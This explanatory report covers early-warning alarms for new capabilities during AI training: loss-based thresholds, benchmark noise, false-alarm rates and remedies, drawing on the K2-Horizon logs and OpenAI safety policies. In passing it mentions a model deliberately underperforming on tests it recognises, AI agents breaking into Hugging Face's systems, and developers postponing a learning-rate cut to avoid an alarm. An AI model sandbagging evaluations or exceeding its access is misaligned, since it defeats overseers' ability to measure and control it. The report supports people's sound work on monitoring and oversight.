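In *K2-Horizon*, the flagship's training loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65 during the first stage of mid-training, when its learning rate finally came down. The model also learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens during that stage, so the lower rate explains only part of the drop. But even a small part would move a crossing a long way, because the flagship's loss fell by only about 0.03 in the last 190,000 steps of pre-training. At that pace, an extra 0.01 of jitter would delay a crossing by some 63,000 steps, or 2.1 trillion tokens.

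Suppose two developers' models have learned equally much, and an alarm is set to trigger when held-out loss falls below 0.70. The first developer lowers its learning rate gradually, and the loss crosses the limit well before the end of the run. The second keeps the rate at its peak, and the loss stays at 0.72 for weeks, then crosses the limit within a few thousand steps of the rate being cut. The second developer's alarm gives almost no warning, because the model already had most of its capabilities before the cut. A developer could also avoid triggering the alarm by postponing the cut.

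A model can cross the limit without further training. A developer could average several checkpoints, as the K2-Horizon team did before mid-training, and this could take the model from 0.71 to 0.69.

An agreement would therefore have to define the state in which developers measure a model. Developers could periodically copy a checkpoint, lower the learning rate on the copy along a fixed schedule and measure the result. A branch of 2,000 steps every 50,000 steps would add 4% to the number of training steps. Averaging recent checkpoints requires almost no extra computation, though it may not reduce the loss as much as lowering the learning rate does. With either method, the date when a model crosses a threshold would depend much less on the run's learning-rate schedule and more on what the model has learned.

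### When developers have to test a model in training

Capability tests would detect gains from reasoning that log-perplexity misses. Most company safety policies provide for some testing before a model is finished. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, finds that testing typically takes place during training and both before and after deployment.

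OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and also during development for models with Critical capability. OpenAI can follow the second rule only if it tests models during development.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. It also calls for stronger evidence throughout training that the model behaves as its developers intend. The company tightened its rules after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

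The most detailed guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI published them in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and using a live monitor that can pause a run before a model's actions cause harm. The company would like to support each decision with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, but it calls this an "aspirational north star". The guidelines do not cover pre-training, even though Pachocki identifies it as the main source of surprising new abilities.

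A test result can already interrupt training. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra models might have a Critical level of cyber capability. It then required its strictest security for all work involving the models, and a significant number of workloads remained paused until they met the new standard. A false alarm at this level would delay such work unnecessarily.

These triggers are events, such as a finished stage of development or a worrying result, rather than fixed numbers of steps or tokens. A model could therefore gain an ability early in a long pre-training run and keep it for weeks before anyone had to look for it.

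Outside testers may help fill the gap. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 that will give four organisations access to some checkpoints. One of them, Goodfire, studies how models work internally and will examine ways to monitor training runs. thezvi argues that this access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

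K2-Horizon's developers kept milestone checkpoints for evaluation, usually one every 5,000 steps. For the flagship, that interval is about 168 billion tokens, compared with the 2.5 billion that induction heads took to form. Tests at this interval would detect a short transition only after it was over, on average 2,500 steps late.

### Scores that collapse and recover

The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model is an extreme example of noisy test scores. At 20,000 steps into the first stage of mid-training, its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points, and its score on the GSM8K mathematics test fell by about 15. *K2-Horizon* reports no loss spike at that point. At the next checkpoint the team evaluated, both scores were higher than before the fall.

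An alarm that compared each score with the previous one would have reported a gain of more than 28 points on MMLU-Pro. Comparing each score with the best earlier one would have avoided most of the error. This rule would not help if a score were falsely high, for example because the training data included the test questions.

The K2-Horizon team doesn't explain the collapse. The model may have been temporarily worse, or it may have answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Rerunning the test on the same checkpoint and reading the answers would help distinguish these explanations. The learning rate was still about two thirds of its peak, which might have made the model less stable. But the flagship had similar brief drops on a reasoning test and a programming test during the last stage of mid-training, when its learning rate was only a tenth of its peak.

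The flagship's scores also show how hard it is to interpret a single reading at the end of each stage:

| Test | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 70.7 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 85.8 | 92.0 | 87.6 | 93.8 |

The programming score fell by 4.4 points and then rose by 6.2. The last rise in the science score was not much bigger, at 6.8 points. That rise is more likely to be real because the team averaged the science test over 16 attempts, but averaging reduces only the randomness in the answers and would not correct for an unusual checkpoint. The team also changed its testing procedure between pre-training and mid-training, and warns against reading the resulting jumps as gains in performance.

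### Measuring the noise between checkpoints

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured more ordinary fluctuations at the Allen Institute for AI. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last n checkpoints, divided by the average score:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - \bar m)^2}$$

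Here mᵢ is the score at checkpoint i and m̄ is the average. For models with a billion parameters, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. If the scores followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.4 points. The 28-point drop in K2-Horizon's 3.7B model was on another test, but it is clearly a different kind of event.

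The team compares this noise with a benchmark's signal, the gap between the best and worst of a group of similar models, divided by their average score. It calculated the ratio of signal to noise for models with a billion parameters, first with each benchmark's usual score and then with the bits per byte of the correct answer:

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 |
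| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.1 | 25.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 |

A ratio of 1.2 means that the gap between the best and worst models is only 1.2 times the standard deviation of a single model's fluctuations. If those fluctuations are independent and follow a bell curve, about one pair of checkpoints in five would show an apparent gain that large by chance. At a ratio of 7.0, this would almost never happen.

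These models were too small to solve many of the mathematics problems, so the usual scores may be less noisy for a large model. The comparison is still a good reason to record the loss on correct answers alongside accuracy, because that loss can show progress before a model gets a whole answer right, as in the ten-token example. But it depends on a reference answer, and a model can break into a computer system in ways that no reference answer contains. Like Pachocki's measure, it also does not measure what a model could achieve by reasoning before it answers.

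Longer tests do not necessarily have a better signal-to-noise ratio. Heineman and colleagues found that some benchmarks had a better ratio with only a tenth of their questions. For MMLU, a subset of 16 subjects had a better ratio than the full set. Many of the noisiest subjects had high error rates in their answer keys.

### Waiting for a second result

Running more tests also produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks on each of the 48 milestone checkpoints in the flagship's second phase, and an alarm goes off whenever a score is more than two standard deviations above its expected level. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, about 11 of the 480 scores would set it off by chance. A threshold of three standard deviations reduces this to less than one, but scores on a benchmark that occasionally collapses and recovers do not follow a bell curve.

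Averaging scores over several checkpoints reduces the noise. Heineman and colleagues found that smoothing scores during training almost always made it easier to predict which models would be better at the end. But averaging delays an alarm. If an ability adds 10 points at once, a five-checkpoint average rises by only 2 points at first. When the noise at each checkpoint is independent, the average becomes a clearer sign of the gain than the latest score only at the third checkpoint after the gain, which is 10,000 steps after the first such checkpoint.

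The median of the last three scores is faster. It filters out a single bad result and reflects a lasting gain at the second checkpoint. A developer could be faster still by testing the checkpoints just before and after the surprising one, which would take no extra training if they were still saved.

None of this helps if the test does not bring out an ability the model has. A pre-training checkpoint may not follow instructions well enough to attempt a task it could do after a little more training. A more advanced model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly, a risk that OpenAI lists among its areas of research. Both problems cause missed signals, and repeating the test would only make a wrong result look more reliable.

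Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and a developer could combine the two alarms by using the held-out loss to decide when to run the most thorough and expensive tests, including extra training to bring out hidden abilities. It might run them each time the loss, measured after a short decay, had fallen by 0.01. This would concentrate the testing where general progress was fastest. But the rare skill in the earlier example lowers the average loss by only 0.0002, a fiftieth of the 0.01 threshold, so the developer would still need cheaper tests for the most dangerous abilities at every milestone checkpoint.

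## How often an alarm based on loss would be wrong

No published study appears to have measured how often a loss-based alarm for new abilities is wrong during a large pre-training run. Researchers have measured error rates for related alarms on smaller models, and K2-Horizon's logs contain enough numbers for rough estimates at full scale. These estimates are illustrative and depend on their assumptions. They suggest that an alarm triggered by every spike would almost always be wrong, while one triggered by lasting drops in loss would miss any skill that affects only a small share of the text.

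### Error rates from smaller models

The closest measurement of a loss alarm comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small dataset. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, and then give dangerous answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested 468 checkpoints from 36 runs. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints exceeded that threshold.

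An alarm that used only the training loss missed 102 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, or 47.0%, and went off for 40 of the 251 safe ones, or 15.9%. About three quarters of its warnings were right, but only because nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous. If the same rates applied to the earlier example of 1,000 stretches with five transitions, the alarm would catch about three transitions and produce about 158 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right.

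This is only a rough guide to pre-training. Misalignment is a change in behaviour that does not necessarily involve a new ability, the runs lasted only about 120 steps, and the alarm was based on the loss at a checkpoint, not the shape of the curve.

Howe studied an actual ability, induction, and included 33 runs in which it could not form. The best internal rule produced no false alarms in those runs, but with only 33 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. The paper reports the loss rule's lead time but not its false-alarm rate.

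Error rates also depend on what counts as an event. Howe first dated an ability to the point where its score reached half its maximum for the run, but an unusually high score late in one run made this date meaningless, so he switched to a fixed score. Wortsman and colleagues' RMS alarm seemed to miss some loss spikes, but they attribute most of these misses to errors in identifying the spikes. Developers would need to agree on a definition of a capability transition before they could count an alarm's errors on a large run.

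### If every spike set off the alarm

An alarm that went off at each of the 154 spike episodes on the accepted trajectory of *K2-Horizon*'s flagship would have sounded about once every 2,900 steps. If one of those alarms had marked a real transition, 0.6% of them would have been right, and if five had, about 3%.

A live monitor would also have raised alarms for the 222 episodes on branches that the team later erased. Of all 376 episodes, one was a real transition, so 0.3% of the alarms would have been right. Many of the extra episodes were repeats of the same spike, so engineers could have dismissed them quickly.

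Some alarms would also coincide with transitions by chance. If the 154 alarms fell at random, a transition lasting 1,000 steps would have a 29% chance of containing at least one, though the real chance is probably lower because spikes cluster. A spike during a known transition would therefore be only weak evidence that the two were connected.

### What remains after filtering out short spikes

The simplest improvement is a persistence rule, which sets off the alarm only if the loss stays unusual for several steps. K2-Horizon's restart monitor required ten high values in a row. Half of the flagship's phase-1 episodes on the accepted trajectory lasted four steps or fewer, so a ten-step rule would have removed at least those.

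A running median would remove more spikes. With a window of 201 steps, which the K2-Horizon team used to smooth one of its plots, a single spike raises the median to its own level only if it lasts more than 100 steps. A lasting drop in loss would lower the median to the new level after 101 steps, so the delay is small. A few long spikes would still show in the median, such as the one that kept the flagship's loss above 2 for 151 steps.

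Neither filter removes lasting shifts, which would then cause most of the false alarms. The flagship had three large downward shifts after pre-training, two when the data and the length of the texts changed and one as the learning rate decayed. If the run also contained one transition large enough to detect, one alarm in four would be right. With the 20 repairs assumed in the OPT-175B example, each of which lowered the loss, one alarm in 21 would be right, or about 5%. Both rates are much higher than 0.6%, but they assume that the transition shows up in the loss.

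A monitor with access to the engineers' log could discount most of these shifts, but not unexpected ones such as the late jump in Marin 32B's training loss.

### How small a gain the average loss can show

If a new skill lowers the loss by d on a share f of the tokens, the average loss falls by

$$\delta = f\,d$$

To detect this drop, a monitor could compare the average loss over n steps before the transition with the average over n steps after it. Suppose that the loss at each step fluctuates independently with standard deviation σ. The typical random error in the difference between the two averages, called its standard error, is σ√(2/n). For the drop to equal three standard errors, each window needs

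$$n = \frac{18\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

steps. The flagship's one-step spike implied a typical fluctuation of about 0.012. With that value for σ, and a skill that lowers the loss by 2 on the tokens it helps with, the windows would have to be this long:

| Share of tokens the skill helps with | Drop in average loss | Steps in each window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 650 |
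| 1 in 2,000 | 0.001 | 2,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 65,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.0001 | 259,000 |

The last comparison would need two windows, each longer than either phase of the flagship's pre-training. Even the 65,000 steps for the rare skill in the earlier example would take about 2.2 trillion tokens, so the alarm would come long after the model had learned the skill.

These figures are optimistic in two ways. A drop of exactly three standard errors crosses a three-standard-error threshold only half the time, because random error is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. Catching 90% of such drops would take windows about twice as long. The fluctuations may also be correlated, since neighbouring batches can contain similar text. If each step's fluctuation had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halved with each additional step between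 them, the windows would need to be three times as long.

A lasting difference between training runs can be slow to show in the loss. *TTrace* (2025) describes a software error that caused no crash, and the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. At a loss of 0.9, that is a difference of 0.027, more than a hundred times the effect of the rare skill. Part of the delay may have been the time the error took to affect training. But a developer looking for a new ability would not have a correct run to compare with, as the researchers did.

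### The effect of the falling trend

The loss falls even when nothing unusual happens. In the flagship's second phase, it fell by about 0.03 over the last 190,000 steps, or 0.00000016 per step. The midpoints of two neighbouring windows of n steps are n steps apart, so this decline alone lowers the second average by 0.00000016 × n. For windows of 65,000 steps, that is about 0.010, or fifty times the drop from the rare skill.

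Without a correction for the trend, normal training alone would set off a three-standard-error alarm more than half the time for any window longer than about 4,700 steps. Shorter windows avoid this problem but cannot reliably detect drops in loss much smaller than 0.001.

A monitor could instead compare the latest change in the loss with the change before it, as the break formula from the BERT study does. This needs three neighbouring windows, with averages A, B and C:

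$$(C - B) - (B - A) = C - 2B + A$$

A steady decline cancels out in C − 2B + A, but the random errors combine to raise the standard error to σ√(6/n). Each window therefore has to be three times as long, or about 7,800 steps for a drop of 0.001. Because the decline slows as training goes on, C − 2B + A is also slightly positive, which hides part of a real drop.

### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more transitions but also produces more false alarms. Suppose that a run of 450,000 steps contains one transition, which lowers the average loss by 0.001. The monitor compares neighbouring windows of 2,600 steps, which gives 172 comparisons. Assume also that it has removed the trend perfectly and that the transition happens exactly between two windows. The last column adds three large, lasting drops that are unrelated to a new ability and do not appear in the log.

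| Threshold, in standard errors | Chance of missing the transition | Expected false alarms from random noise | Share of alarms that are right, noise only | Share that are right, with three unlogged drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 27 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 16% | 3.9 | 18% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.2 | 68% | 13% |
| 4 | 84% | 0.005 | 97% | 5% |

A higher threshold filters out more random noise, but because of the unlogged drops, it makes each alarm more trustworthy only up to a point. Between three and four standard errors, the threshold excludes most real transitions of this size, while the much larger unrelated drops still cross it. A developer cannot solve this by reacting only to dramatic changes, which are more likely to come from data or settings.

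Howe found a different trade-off in 466 small grokking runs. A rule that combined several measurements had few false alarms under normal conditions, with a median lead of 10,400 steps. It stopped giving useful warnings when changes to the training method shifted when the models generalized. Those changes affected the same measurements that had suppressed false alarms. A simpler rule kept working but was more prone to false alarms on runs that only appeared to be learning. An alarm tuned on a stable stretch of a large run might fail in the same way after a repair or a change of data.

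Some tasks may have no acceptable threshold. In another set of grokking runs, no rule that Howe tried kept the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Runs that could never generalize showed more apparent progress than successful runs did just before generalizing.

### Which remedies reduce which errors

| Remedy | Extra cost | Effect on false alarms | Effect on missed signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate loss for each domain | Very low | Fewer from repairs, more from the extra comparisons | Far fewer for skills limited to one domain |
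| Replay from an earlier checkpoint | About 500 to 3,500 steps per alarm | Fewer | None |
| Repeated runs with different seeds | One full run per seed | Fewer | Fewer if the timing is similar in each run |
| Tests of a named ability | Modest, at every checkpoint tested | Fewer when used to check another alarm | Fewer for that ability |
| Internal measures | Low per checkpoint, after costly preparation | Fewer if calibrated on similar runs | Fewer for abilities with a known mechanism |

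Separating the loss by domain gives the most improvement for the effort, because the program already computes a loss for every token. Suppose the rare skill helps only with a certain kind of code, which makes up 1% of the training text. The skill then affects 1 in 100 tokens of that code and lowers the code's average loss by 0.02. The domain's loss is noisier because it averages over fewer tokens. If the noise comes entirely from which tokens are in the batch, σ rises tenfold to 0.12. Each window then needs about 650 steps instead of 65,000. More generally, when every token that uses the skill is in a domain that makes up a share q of the text, the required window shrinks to q times its original length.

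A cut in the learning rate should lower the loss in most domains at once, so a drop in only one is better evidence of a specific skill. But tracking many domains creates more chances for a false alarm. With 100 domains and windows of 650 steps, a monitor would make about 69,000 comparisons during the flagship's pre-training. At a threshold of three standard errors, about 94 would set off the alarm by chance. Raising the threshold to 4.5 and lengthening the windows to about 1,500 steps would reduce this to about 0.1, and the windows would still be far shorter than those for the average loss. This method works poorly for a skill that improves predictions a little everywhere, and the developer has to choose domains where the skill might appear.

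Replay tests can show that an alarm was false, but they cannot find a transition that raised no alarm. Replaying every spike would also take too much compute. At 500 steps each, replays of the flagship's 154 episodes would take 77,000 steps, or 17% of pre-training. At 3,500 steps each, roughly the length of the replay that got the flagship past its spike near step 199,540, they would take more steps than pre-training. If filters and the engineers' log left ten alarms unexplained, replaying those ten would add between 1% and 8% to the steps in pre-training.

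Repeating a run with different seeds could show whether an event was an accident, but almost nobody can afford to train a flagship model twice. Even with repeated runs, an event that occurs in only one run at a given point could still be real learning, because the Pythia runs learned some tasks at very different steps.

A smaller model trained on the same batches would be a cheaper comparison. If the two models' losses have fluctuations of the same size σ and a correlation of r, the variance of the difference between them is

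$$2\,(1-r)\,\sigma^2$$

With r at 0.9, the variance is a fifth of the original, so the windows can be a fifth as long. If r is below 0.5, the comparison increases the noise. Anyone could measure r from the public logs for K2-Horizon's paired models.

Tests of a named ability work well as a second check. Suppose a test detects an ability 90% of the time when it is present and wrongly reports it 5% of the time when it is absent. If a developer ran the test after each of the 154 spike alarms, and one of those alarms had marked a real transition, about 11% of the confirmed alarms would be right. If 13% of the alarms were right before testing, which is the best case with unlogged drops, nearly three quarters of the confirmed alarms would be right.

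This calculation assumes that the test and the loss alarm err independently. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model's scores fell suddenly without a loss spike, which suggests that the test and the alarm can err separately. After a long spike, however, the loss and the scores may improve together as the model recovers, and the test would then confirm a false alarm.

### Error rates for internal measures

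Internal measures have the best published error rates, though only in small or narrowly defined experiments. Nghiem and colleagues measured how far a model's activations had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. This alarm missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and went off for 2.0% of safe ones. If these rates held in the example with 1,000 stretches, it would catch nearly all five transitions and produce about 20 false alarms, so about a fifth of its warnings would be right. In the experiment, all five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so a developer might have found them useful as early warnings.

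The alarm rarely gave advance notice, however. Across 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It also depended heavily on calibration. One version missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a different model with 14 billion parameters, and it still missed 16.4% after the team recalibrated it on that model. Recalibration requires runs that became dangerous, which a developer waiting for an unprecedented ability does not have.

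Howe's internal rule gave much more notice, but its first version could easily give false alarms. It was triggered by attention to the previous token, which usually develops before induction. In an artificial language that Howe designed to make this attention useful for another reason, the rule gave false alarms in all ten runs where induction was impossible. A revised rule also required the first signs of the copying behaviour. It gave no false alarms in those runs and had a median lead of 1,900 steps where induction did form.

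When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the precursor and induction became 2.27 times as long. Induction usually formed at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor appeared. If a dangerous ability followed the same pattern, a precursor at step 100,000 would give about 19,000 steps of warning, but Howe tested the pattern only for induction.

The evidence is weaker for measures that don't require a named ability. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), researchers switched a small image model to very small batches partway through training. After 25 batches, an internal measure clearly separated it from an unchanged run, while the difference in loss, 0.060, was within the normal noise. But they had only one run of each kind and chose their thresholds afterwards. They write that they would need many seeds and a plot of correct against false detections at every threshold before quoting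 detection times.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) describes a measure of the loss surface's curvature that began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before small arithmetic models generalized. Artificially increasing the curvature did not speed up generalization, so a rise might not always mean that a new ability will follow.

One of Howe's own measures is a reason for caution about both results. It needed no labels and seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms in new runs. It had mostly been detecting his changes to the training method, and the image-model experiment has not ruled out the same problem.

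Howe recommends that developers build a library of runs in which a chosen ability cannot form. They could use these runs to measure how often an alarm goes off when the ability is absent. Small versions would be affordable, since he trained his own models on a single consumer graphics card. To be useful for a large run, the library would also need to include the spikes, repairs and data changes that occur in large runs, which his small models did not have.
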